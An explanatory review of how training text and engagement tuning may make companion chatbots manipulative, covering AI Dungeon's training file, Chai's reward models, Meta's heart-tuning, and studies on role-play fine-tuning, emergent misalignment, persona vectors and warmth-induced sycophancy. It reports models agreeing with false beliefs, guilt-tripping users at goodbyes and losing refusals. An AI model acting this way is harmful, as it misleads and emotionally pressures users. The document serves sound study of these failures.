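A developer who kept only the best-liked stories, as a simple way of finding good writing, would probably end up with a somewhat larger share of abuse without intending to. Works with the abuse warning drew about 24 more likes from identifiable readers than chance would predict. For sexual abuse, the difference was 19. The average work had 150 such likes.

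### Logged chats

Some developers train on conversations with other companion chatbots instead of books. PIPPA is the best-documented collection of this kind. From December 2022, volunteers used a small program to copy their own Character.AI chats and send them to PygmalionAI, a community building open role-play models. The public version has 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters. Each conversation includes the character's card.

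A model trained on PIPPA learns partly from another company's model, because Character.AI's software wrote the characters' side of every chat. If those characters tended to sulk when users said goodbye, the new model could learn to write characters that do the same.

The heaviest users supply most of the text. The median conversation is 10 turns long, but the mean is 40 and the longest has 11,491, so the shorter half of the conversations can contain at most about an eighth of the turns. Most of the text therefore comes from long chats, where users are presumably getting something they like.

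Gosling and Dale did not count abusive themes. They removed personal details as well as they could, but did not check every chat and warn that some may be unsuitable. Creators labeled their characters by genre, most often anime, fantasy or action, and a possessive boyfriend could appear under any genre.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is the clearest public case in which users traced disturbing output to a particular training file. It is a text adventure game, not a companion app, in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, addressing the player as "you". Nick Walton released the version that made it famous in December 2019, and it had about a million players by February 2020. He had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on 93 stories from a website where amateurs publish interactive fiction. His company, Latitude, later moved the game to GPT-3 and used the same training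 file.

Two days after the release, Walton confirmed on Twitter that the file in the game's public code repository was the training data. He removed it the next day, but anyone could still recover it because the repository kept old versions.

According to *OpenAI and Filters*, a statement on AI Dungeon's help site, the game's developer, Latitude, learned in 2021 that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid such stories. With little time to respond, Latitude rushed out a simple filter that blocked many innocent stories. An automated system banned some players by mistake, and staff read players' stories until August 2021, which many players saw as an invasion of privacy.

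Some players suspected that the game was producing the forbidden material by itself. One of them, Aurora, recovered the old file and searched it for violent and sexual terms. *AuroraPurgatio* reports a large amount of violent and sexual content, including kidnapping, torture, sexual assault and the abuse and killing of minors, as well as racist and homophobic passages. Latitude's staff had picked the 93 stories by hand.

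Aurora then looked for traces of the file in the game. The stories use invented names, including Count Grey and the svelk, a race of dark elves. Players had been meeting these characters for so long that they had become a running joke. When Aurora typed the names in May 2021, the game tended to put the characters in the kinds of scene they came from.

Invented names help show which text a model learned from. A model could have picked up torture scenes from any number of books, but the svelk must come from someone who had written about them. However, the stories were on a public website, so OpenAI might already have trained its base models on some of them. Typing in a name also invites a scene about that character, so the unprompted appearances are better evidence. Players met the same few characters repeatedly, which suggests the source was the 93 stories rather than the web at large. Comparing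 the game with an untuned GPT-3 would have settled the question, but Aurora did not do this.

The company behind AI Dungeon largely accepted the charge. It said in a statement that it should have screened the data better, and that it had removed the unsafe content and trained a new model. But the game kept producing unsafe text, and the company later found that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data. It also admitted that some players had been banned for content they had not written.

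That retraining was close to a proper experiment, because the company changed the fine-tuning text but kept using OpenAI's models. Cleaning the 93 stories was not enough to fix the problem, but the company did not publish how often unsafe scenes appeared before and after, so we don't know how much of the problem came from those stories.

The case shows that a small, carelessly chosen set of stories can leave recognizable characters in a much larger model. It is weaker evidence of how a companion chatbot treats its user, because the villains in the file mostly hurt other characters, and sometimes the "you" of the story hurts them.

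### What happens to the tags and warnings

The people who write and read this fiction choose it knowingly. Someone who opens a story tagged for abuse has seen the tag and can stop reading at any point, and enjoying a possessive hero in a book doesn't mean wanting a possessive partner. Kovacs and colleagues say that nobody should ban sensitive content, but that readers should be able to avoid it. Bandy and Vincent agree that adults who knowingly read adult books come to little harm, but they worry that people who read a language model's output often get no warning about its content.

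Much of the warning about a story's content is lost when a developer turns it into training text. Tags are usually on the work's web page, outside the story, so a program that saves only the story omits them. One version of BookCorpus also combines the sentences of every book into two large files, with nothing to separate a thriller from a romance.

Models train on text in pieces, so even a warning inside a book gets separated from most of the story. The coffee-shop romance in BookCorpus still opens with a notice that it is for adults. But if a developer cuts a 60,000-word novel into pieces of 1,500 words, only one of the forty will contain the notice.

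Losing the labels may also affect what the model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of love scenes come from stories tagged as dark, that the lover says something possessive in 30% of those scenes, and that he does so in 2% of the others. A model that sees the tags can learn both rates. A model that doesn't see them will learn the average for an unmarked love scene:

$$0.10\times 30\% + 0.90\times 2\% = 4.8\%$$

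This is more than twice the rate for the stories without the tag. Other clues in the scene would close some of the gap, since dark romances tend to sound dark from the first page. But a companion chat often opens with a neutral line like "hi, how was your day", which gives the model few such clues.

Developers can keep the labels in the training text. In the annotated part of lit-6B's fiction, a header before each text gives details such as the title, author, genre, tags and style, according to ATYUN's *Lit-6B*, a Chinese copy of the model's description. People who use the model can write a similar header to get a particular kind of story. In principle, a companion company could use such a header to ask for gentle or abusive romance, and the user would not see it.

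Even perfect labels would help the model more than the user. A reader sees a story's tags before starting it, but someone who gets a possessive message from a companion app hasn't agreed to it unless the character's name or description indicated what to expect.

### Why a search of the text isn't enough

For most commercial companions, nobody outside the company can tell what text the model was trained on. Gosling and Dale had more than a million messages from Character.AI chats and could only guess at its model's training text. They noticed that its replies were longer than the users' messages, and suggested that the company might have used a high-quality role-play corpus. Chai and AI Dungeon are exceptions, because Chai named its model and AI Dungeon's training file leaked through an old version of its code.

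Even with a full list of a company's training books, we could not tell whether they made its companion possessive. The same books contain many patient and kind lovers, and later training can make either kind of character more or less likely to appear. BookCorpus helped to train BERT, which Google used to interpret search queries without drawing complaints about jealous behaviour. To measure the stories' effect, someone has to train copies of one model on different text and compare how they treat people.

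## Fine-tuning experiments: does the training text change how a model treats people?

Since at least 2020, researchers have trained copies of the same model on different text and compared the results. The experiments below measured norm-breaking stories, hateful language, help with dangerous requests and agreement with false beliefs. None of them trained a model on romance or fan fiction and counted how often it guilt-tripped or threatened a user, so they are only indirect evidence about companion chatbots.

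### Three collections of stories

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), Peng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a small GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) on three collections of stories. The science fiction collection had 2,276 plot summaries from fan sites. ROCstories had 52,666 five-sentence stories about everyday events, such as going for a jog. The third had 900 sentences from *Plotto*, a book of plot ideas for writers of popular fiction. Each copy then added one sentence to each of a set of prompts, and a classifier labeled whether the sentence described norm-breaking behavior.

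Frazier and colleagues had built the original classifier in 2019 by training BERT on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so the characters serve as labels for bad and good behavior. Peng and colleagues adapted this classifier to science fiction and to *Plotto*. The classifier worked badly on the everyday stories, so they collected new labels and trained a separate one for those. They also paid crowd workers to judge the sentences, and the classifiers agreed with the majority of workers 81% to 91% of the time.

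They then tried to reduce the norm-breaking with a second round of training. Each copy wrote new sentences, the classifier labeled them, and the training penalized the copy for the norm-breaking ones. The table gives the share of norm-breaking sentences before and after this round.

| Training text | Before, classifier | Before, crowd workers | After, classifier | After, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
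| *Plotto* | 81% | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| Everyday stories | 64% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Science fiction | 35% | 27% | 16% | 18% |

The gap between 81% and 35% looks like strong evidence that the training text matters, but the prompts seem to have differed too. When Peng and colleagues checked their classifiers, they took the prompts from each collection's own test sentences, and they seem to have done the same in the main comparison. A prompt from *Plotto* may already describe a swindle, so a crime would be a natural continuation. The figures for *Plotto* and the everyday stories also come from only about 50 sentences each. Oddly, stories about jogging and school tests led to more norm-breaking than science fiction did. The classifiers can't be the whole explanation, because the crowd workers' judgments show the same order, but people may hold characters in everyday stories and science fiction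 to different standards.

A less prominent comparison in the same paper is more convincing because it kept the source of the text the same and changed the proportion of toxic comments. Peng and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 only on toxic online comments and another on an equal mix of toxic and harmless ones. Crowd workers judged 57% of the first copy's sentences toxic and 33% of the second's. After the penalty round, the figures were 31% and 29%, so later training nearly erased the difference.

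All of these are single sentences, and the story sentences are mostly about characters. One that counted as norm-breaking was "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy," which describes a character and doesn't mistreat the reader.

### Harmless text can also change a model

Developers who fine-tune an open model often start from a version its maker has already trained to be helpful and polite. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested how much of that politeness remains after further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They gave every version 2,400 prompts, about half of them highly toxic, and used a classifier to detect hateful language in the output.

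| Model | Base model | Maker's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Five of the six models became more toxic after training on harmless text. Hawkins and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models may have forgotten some of their makers' safety training, in which case their toxicity should move back toward the base model's rate. Or they may have picked up patterns from Dolly, in which case different models should end up at similar rates. The figures don't settle which explanation is right. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 went most of the way back to their base rates, which fits the first, but the older Gemma went well past its base rate. All six models ended up between 5.8% and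 8.8%, which fits the second, but the base models' rates were already fairly close together.

If a developer fine-tunes a polite model on love stories to make a companion chatbot and it becomes nasty, the stories might be to blame, but fine-tuning on unrelated text might have had the same effect. To tell the difference, the experimenter needs to train another copy of the original model on an equal amount of bland text, such as recipes.

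Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular versions of these models fine-tuned and shared online by hobbyists and small firms. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic text 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3%, but a similar attempt to remove refusals from Gemma 2 barely changed its rate (0.8%, up from 0.6%). Tuning a Gemma model for customer support raised its rate from 1.1% to 2.4%. None of the shared models came with published safety tests, so a companion company that built on one would have to run its own.

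The classifier checks for abuse aimed at religious, ethnic or other groups, so it would almost certainly not flag a line like "I knew you'd abandon me."

### Training a model to be one character

The most direct evidence on role-play text comes from Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *Beware of Your Po!* (2025). They used RoleBench, which contains questions answered in the voices of 95 English-language characters, most of them from films and television. They trained a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B on each character's answers, then gave every copy 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify each reply as a refusal or not.

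The original model refused 98.5% of the requests, and the 95 role-play models refused 74.8% on average, so the share not refused rose from 1.5% to 25.2%. The refusal rate fell by 23.7 percentage points; the paper's figure of 24.05% is relative to the original rate. The average role-play score, which measures how closely a model's answers match the reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

Refusal rates varied widely by character. In a closer study of ten of the characters, the copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests. The copy trained as Gaston, the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies trained as Stephen Hawking and a character called Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%, respectively.

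Zhao and colleagues compared the role-play models with the original model but didn't train a copy on bland text for comparison. Some of the average drop may therefore be the kind of general erosion from fine-tuning that Hawkins and colleagues found. But that can't easily explain the 70-point gap between the Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine copies. Both started from the same model, so the gap most likely comes from the training text.

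Their remedy, SaRFT, tries to keep the character while losing less of the safety training. It first compares how likely two prompted versions of the original model are to write the reply in each training example. One version is told to play the character. The other gets the same instructions plus an order to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. SaRFT flags an example as harmful when the second version is more likely than the first to write the reply. It flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

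The model then trains on all the examples, with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the character. The second penalizes it for moving away from the original model's behavior on the flagged examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The table shows average refusal rates for the ten characters over three sets of harmful requests.

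| Model | Original | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

Role-play scores were almost the same under both kinds of training, so the extra safety did little to weaken role-play by that measure. Most of the safety gain did not depend on the careful flagging. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples instead of the flagged ones, Llama 3 still refused 82.9% of requests. So about 10 of the 14 points that SaRFT recovered came from holding the model near its original behavior on some of the examples, and about 4 came from choosing which ones.

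For companion chatbots, the study's main weakness is that AdvBench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests, while an abusive companion mistreats a user who may have asked for nothing. A model could explain how to pick a lock and still treat the user kindly, or refuse every illegal request and sulk whenever the user goes out. The researchers had a model trained to be Gaston, who tries to force a woman to marry him after she turns him down, so a scripted user who declined his proposal would have been a useful addition to their tests.

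### How one bad habit spreads

A related finding, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025 as emergent misalignment, suggests why learning to talk like Gaston could make a model more willing to help with crimes. Researchers fine-tune a well-behaved model on many examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior, then ask it about unrelated things. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), training on bad advice or insecure code can lead a model to make illegal recommendations or express disturbing views.

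The persona selection account described earlier predicts this kind of spread. If it is right, a companion trained on guilt trips might also make threats, even if the company had removed every threat from the training text.

However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread varies from one test question to another. They recorded the model's internal activity as it read the questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to predict some of the variation in how badly the model answered them afterward. The outcome therefore seems to depend on the starting model as well as the new text, so a set of stories that makes one model cruel might do much less to another.

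Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the learning schedule to teach the narrow behavior without it spreading. No strong training run produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. When they compared the model's activity before and after training, the changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the test prompts. We would expect this overlap if fine-tuning had changed something general about the model, such as the character it plays.

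Jealous dialogue is very different from bad code and bad advice, and a jealous man in a novel isn't giving the reader instructions. It would take an experiment to show whether possessiveness spreads in the same way.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, could help an experimenter find out whether a training set made a model possessive without reading thousands of chats. A persona vector represents a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains how to find one.

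The researcher writes one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it, and has the model answer a set of questions under each. A second language model scores the answers for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards those that fail on either. The next step is to record the network's activity at one layer while it produces the remaining answers, and average it over each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

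$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

To check that the direction controls the trait, the researcher adds a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the model's activity while it writes and sees whether the trait becomes stronger in the output. Subtracting the vector should weaken the trait. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can use this method to suppress an unwanted trait after fine-tuning without retraining the model, and the automatic version needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

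Developers can also use the vectors to monitor fine-tuning and to filter unsafe training data. One way to check a training example is to run it through the model and measure how far the resulting activity lies along $\mathbf{v}$, compared with the model's own reply to the same message:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\big(\mathbf{h}(x,y)-\mathbf{h}(x,y_0)\big)\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

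Here $y$ is the reply in the training data and $y_0$ is the model's own. A high score suggests that training on the example would increase the trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), rudeness and humor, but the method isn't limited to those traits. A researcher could look for a possessiveness vector by using one prompt for a possessive partner and one for a secure partner, then use the vector to score every scene in a corpus of romance novels. This would catch lines that a search for obscenities misses. It might also flag a scene in which a heroine recognizes her husband's jealousy as a danger and leaves him, so the researcher would need to check the score's predictions by training with and without the flagged scenes.

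Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the method to find out when these traits form. They extracted vectors from published intermediate versions of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and even the early ones steered the finished chatbot. Later training mostly weakened or strengthened the traits. Training on example replies suppressed only rudeness. Evil and sycophancy declined at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

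This supports the idea that a base model can play a cruel character before any company turns it into a product. It also raises the worry that companies that fine-tune a finished chatbot on fiction could strengthen a trait its maker had weakened. The study doesn't test whether this happens, or show which texts gave the model the trait.

### Training a model to be warm

Few companion companies would deliberately train a model on villains, but many want one that sounds caring. Ibrahim and colleagues tested what else changes when a model learns to sound caring. Their experiment is the best designed of those described here because they changed the style of the training text while trying to keep its content the same.

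The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping the meaning and the facts. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions, which call for replies that sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The researchers fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and fine-tuned models the same questions.

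The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry he feels that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

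Several controls make it likely that warmth was the cause:

- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in itself did not do the damage.
- Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points for Llama 8B on the knowledge test.
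- Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Warm replies were shorter, but after adjusting for length the average increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

Giving three of the models a hidden prompt to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The comparison matters for companion chatbots because companies can make them affectionate through either fine-tuning or a prompt.

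Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. They also don't know why warmth has this effect. Warm people in the original training text may tend to avoid contradicting others, or earlier training on human preferences may have rewarded agreement.

The habit of giving way to users, which leads a model to agree that the Earth is flat, could do harm in a companion chat. A lonely user might say that his friends only pretend to like him, and a warm companion that agreed would be helping to isolate him, much as a possessive partner would. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Agreeing that the Earth is flat isn't abuse, though, and giving way to a user is, if anything, the opposite of trying to control him.

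One reply in the earlier version of the paper shows a different side effect. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model gave the wrong man's name, along with an apology for an earlier mix-up and thanks to the user for pointing it out, though the question mentions no mix-up. A companion chatbot's reply of "You're leaving again?" to someone who has never left before invents a shared past in the same way.

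### The missing experiment on romance

An experiment on romance could follow the design of the warmth study. An experimenter would collect a few thousand love scenes in which one partner says good night, goes out with friends or turns down sex. A language model would rewrite only the other partner's reaction, once as possessive and once as kind, and people would check a sample of the rewrites. The experimenter would then fine-tune one copy of an open model on the possessive scenes and another on the kind ones. A third copy would be trained on the same amount of dull text, to measure the erosion that any fine-tuning causes.

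Every copy would then play the same companion from the same neutral character card. Scripted users would say good night, mention their friends, ask for space or refuse sex. Raters who didn't know which copy they were reading would count the replies that contained guilt pressure, threats, insults or coercion. If the true rates of such replies were 5% for the possessive copy and 2% for the kind one, the experimenter would need roughly 600 independent replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experimenter should also repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs on the same text can produce different models.

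Comparing the results would show where the behavior comes from. If only the possessive copy mistreats users, the way lovers behave in the stories matters. If the kind copy also mistreats them but the dull one doesn't, something else about love stories is responsible. If all three treat users worse than the original model does, fine-tuning most likely weakened the effects of its safety training.

Two more copies of the model would make the experiment more realistic. Only some stories in real collections are abusive, so one copy could train on a mixture with 5% possessive scenes, close to the rough estimate for abuse warnings on Archive of Our Own. Another could train on the possessive scenes with their content tags attached, to test whether the tags keep the model from acting possessively in ordinary chats.

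A small version of the experiment wouldn't cost much. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single modest graphics processor rented through Google Colab. It would be harder to find out whether any effect would last in a finished product. Researchers should put all the copies through the same round of preference training and then test them again, because in the toxic-comment experiment by Peng and colleagues, a later round of training cut a gap from 24 points to 2.

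## How companies tune companions for engagement

After choosing the training text, companion companies usually tune the model, or how it picks replies, so that people chat longer or come back more often. Microsoft, Chai and Meta have published detailed accounts of how they did this, including results from live tests on many users. The accounts contain much less about how the tuned chatbots treated people, because the developers were measuring engagement.

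### XiaoIce and the length of a chat

XiaoIce, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, was the first companion chatbot to reach a mass audience. It predates modern large language models, and by 2018 it took about 70% of its replies from its own past conversations. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018), Zhou, Li and colleagues explain that they optimized it for conversation-turns per session, the average number of exchanges in one sitting. XiaoIce averaged 23, compared with 14.6 for the systems in Amazon's 2018 chatbot competition.

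The developers knew that a chatbot could inflate this number by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which lengthens the chat because the user has to explain. Few users return after such chats, so the developers averaged the number over one to six months and also counted active users.

One component of XiaoIce looked for signs of boredom, such as a user typing only "OK" or "I see", to decide when to change the subject. In a month-long A/B test, it added half a turn to the average session. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a user says he is bored and then that he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead, adds that it will be dreaming of its favorite singer, and soon offers to send him one of the singer's songs. He stays, listens to it and asks about concerts. In another of their sample chats, a user says she is going to sleep and XiaoIce replies that it is too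 cold to sleep.

These replies are charming rather than cruel, and none makes the user feel guilty. But a system scored on the number of turns in a conversation can raise its score by getting a user who says "I'm going to bed" to keep talking.

Zhou and colleagues themselves worried that users might become addicted to a personality too perfect to exist in a human, or cut themselves off from other people. One voice conversation lasted more than six hours, so they ended every session after 30 minutes to force a break. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed if a user tried to start a long chat at 2 a.m. An earlier paper on the system, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), instead presents long sessions as a demonstration of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives, including one in China that ran for 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours.

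### How Chai turned ordinary use into labels

Chai's method, which Irvine and colleagues tested in 2023, needs no paid annotators. The company had 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, along with a record of what the user did next. From that record the researchers made three kinds of label:

- Under the continuation label, a reply counts as good if the user sends at least $K$ more messages afterward. With $K=1$, any answer at all is enough. $K=2$ worked better, and higher values didn't help further.
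- Under the reroll label, a reply counts as good if the user doesn't ask for a different one.
- The rating label uses the stars that the app requested for 5% of replies. A reply counts as good if it gets at least a chosen number of stars out of four.

They then trained a reward model to predict the label. It was a version of GPT-2, in most tests far smaller than the chatbot it was judging, and in its later form it read only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words. For a reply $r$, its score is

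$$R(r)=P(\text{label is good}\mid r,\ \text{recent chat})$$

The chatbot, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels, stayed the same. At each turn it generated $N$ candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. $N$ was usually 4. Raising it to 16 lengthened conversations by about another 14%, but each extra candidate takes computing time. Slow replies also shorten conversations, by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay.

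The continuation label could reward the guilt-inducing goodbye from the invented exchange. If the companion answers "Sleep well!" and the user closes the app, the label marks the reply as a failure. It marks "You're leaving again?" as a success if the user writes back twice, whether out of fascination or guilt.

The label could reward guilt trips, but how much Chai's reward model learned to favor them, if at all, depends on how users responded. Perhaps most people who say good night leave no matter what the companion answers, which would give the model little to learn. Users who dislike the sulking reply may also reroll it, and the reroll label would then count against it.

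### Choosing among four replies

Even a reward model that strongly favored guilt could only choose among the replies the chatbot had written. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the candidates at a goodbye are guilt trips, that the four candidates are independent, and that the reward model always scores a guilt trip above anything else. The user then sees one whenever at least one of the four candidates is a guilt trip:

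$$1-(1-0.05)^4=1-0.95^4\approx 18.5\%$$

Selection nearly quadruples the rate without any change to the chatbot's training. The rate would be 34% with eight candidates and 56% with sixteen.

The same selection process can also reduce guilt trips. If the reward model always scored them lowest, the user would see one only when all four candidates were guilt trips, or about once in 160,000 goodbyes. If its scores didn't depend on guilt, the rate would stay at 5%. If it scored guilt trips highest in a fifth of chats and its scores didn't depend on guilt in the rest, the rate would rise to 7.7%, which a developer reading a few dozen chats would not notice.

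Choosing one of four candidate replies can make a behavior at most four times as common, and a reward model can't choose a guilt trip if the chatbot never writes one. The result therefore depends on both the training text and the reward model. If a chatbot had learned from text in which lovers are patient and secure, a bad reward model would have far fewer abusive replies to choose from.

### What Chai's live tests found

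Irvine and colleagues report that their approach lengthened conversations by up to 70% and, compared with a chatbot without a reward model, raised retention by more than 30%. Retention here means the share of new users still chatting on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

The two headline figures come from different comparisons. Most of the tests of conversation length lasted about twelve hours. The retention figure comes from a thirty-day test of three reward models, and the model with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

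| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rerolls | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest chats improved retention the least, while the one that hardly lengthened them improved it twice as much. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points each, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. Still, the table is evidence against treating chat length as a measure of retention. It isn't clear why the model trained to prevent rerolls kept more users. People may return to a companion that avoids replies they dislike, but this model didn't prevent more rerolls than the others did.

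Star ratings were a weak guide to engagement. About 84% were the full four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points). Predicting whether a reply would get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding perfect ones.

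In another test, fine-tuning and a reward model each lengthened conversations, without reinforcing each other. The researchers compared Chai's chatbot with one that the role-play community PygmalionAI had fine-tuned from the same base model. Without any reward model, the PygmalionAI version had conversations 16.4% longer. Adding the reward model to Chai's own version increased conversation length by 36.9%. The two changes together increased it by 54.3%, close to the sum of the separate increases. The same pattern may not hold for guilt trips, because nobody counted them.

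A year later, Chai found another way to keep users without building a bigger model. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three chatbots of 6 to 13 billion parameters, picking one at random for each reply. Each model received the whole conversation, including the other two's replies. Over thirty days, the blend held users' attention better than any of the three alone and better than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters by their count. The comparison with GPT-3.5 may be a little unfair, since Chai's reward model also chose the small models' replies and the paper mentions no such help for GPT-3.5.

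Lu and colleagues judged quality entirely by how many users came back and how much time they spent. They suggest that the three models pick up each other's strengths through the shared conversation, so presumably they could pick up each other's faults too. If one model tended to produce sulky replies, the other two would receive those replies as input and continue the scene. Anyone tracing an abusive chat on such a system would first have to find out which model wrote which line.

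### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has tried tuning a chatbot on approval instead of chat length. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

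The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether users would give a response a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. The researchers then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on hearts. Each copy answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

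| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The model with the largest weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving (last column). Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a new farewell each time. Both tuned models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the untuned one.

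This is the clearest case in these papers of engagement tuning causing a behavior nobody wanted. The researchers changed only one weight in the training, and the unwanted goodbyes increased with it.

The behavior is also the opposite of a clingy goodbye. Chai's continuation label would favor a companion that stops people from leaving, while Meta's hearts favored one that encourages them to leave. Developers call both signals measures of engagement, even though they reward opposite behavior at the same point in a chat. A company that says it tunes for engagement therefore tells us very little about how its companion is likely to behave, unless it also says which user action it rewards.

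Another side effect was that the heart model sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter this. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a companion company would be most tempted to use the method.

Han and colleagues found these changes by reading samples and running a program that rates how positive a text is. They acknowledge that this approach doesn't scale and misses subtle changes. If a companion became slightly more reproachful with people about to log off, particularly in an affectionate way, that would be much harder to spot than an obvious change such as an assistant answering gibberish with a goodbye.

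### CharacterFlywheel

Meta's account of its AI characters, by Nie and colleagues in March 2026, is the most detailed description any company has published of engagement tuning for companion chatbots. The team built 15 versions of the model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after.

Annotators read or held conversations with a character and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Their preferences were the main part of a composite reward.

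The team used predictions of users' thumbs-ups and further messages only as secondary signals. It considered them unsuitable for direct optimization through reinforcement learning (training in which the model writes replies and learns from their scores). One reason, similar to the problem with hearts, is that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery and good wishes are common, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learns to flatter. Another is that the frequency of these signals varies with the type of chat, so a reward model could predict them well by recognizing a romantic role-play, without judging the quality of the reply.

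This arrangement makes tuning less likely to reward replies for making users feel guilty, because an annotator who ranks two replies to a goodbye isn't the person being guilt-tripped and has no need to apologize. But annotators were told to pick the more engaging reply, and some may have picked jealous outbursts because they can be gripping to read.

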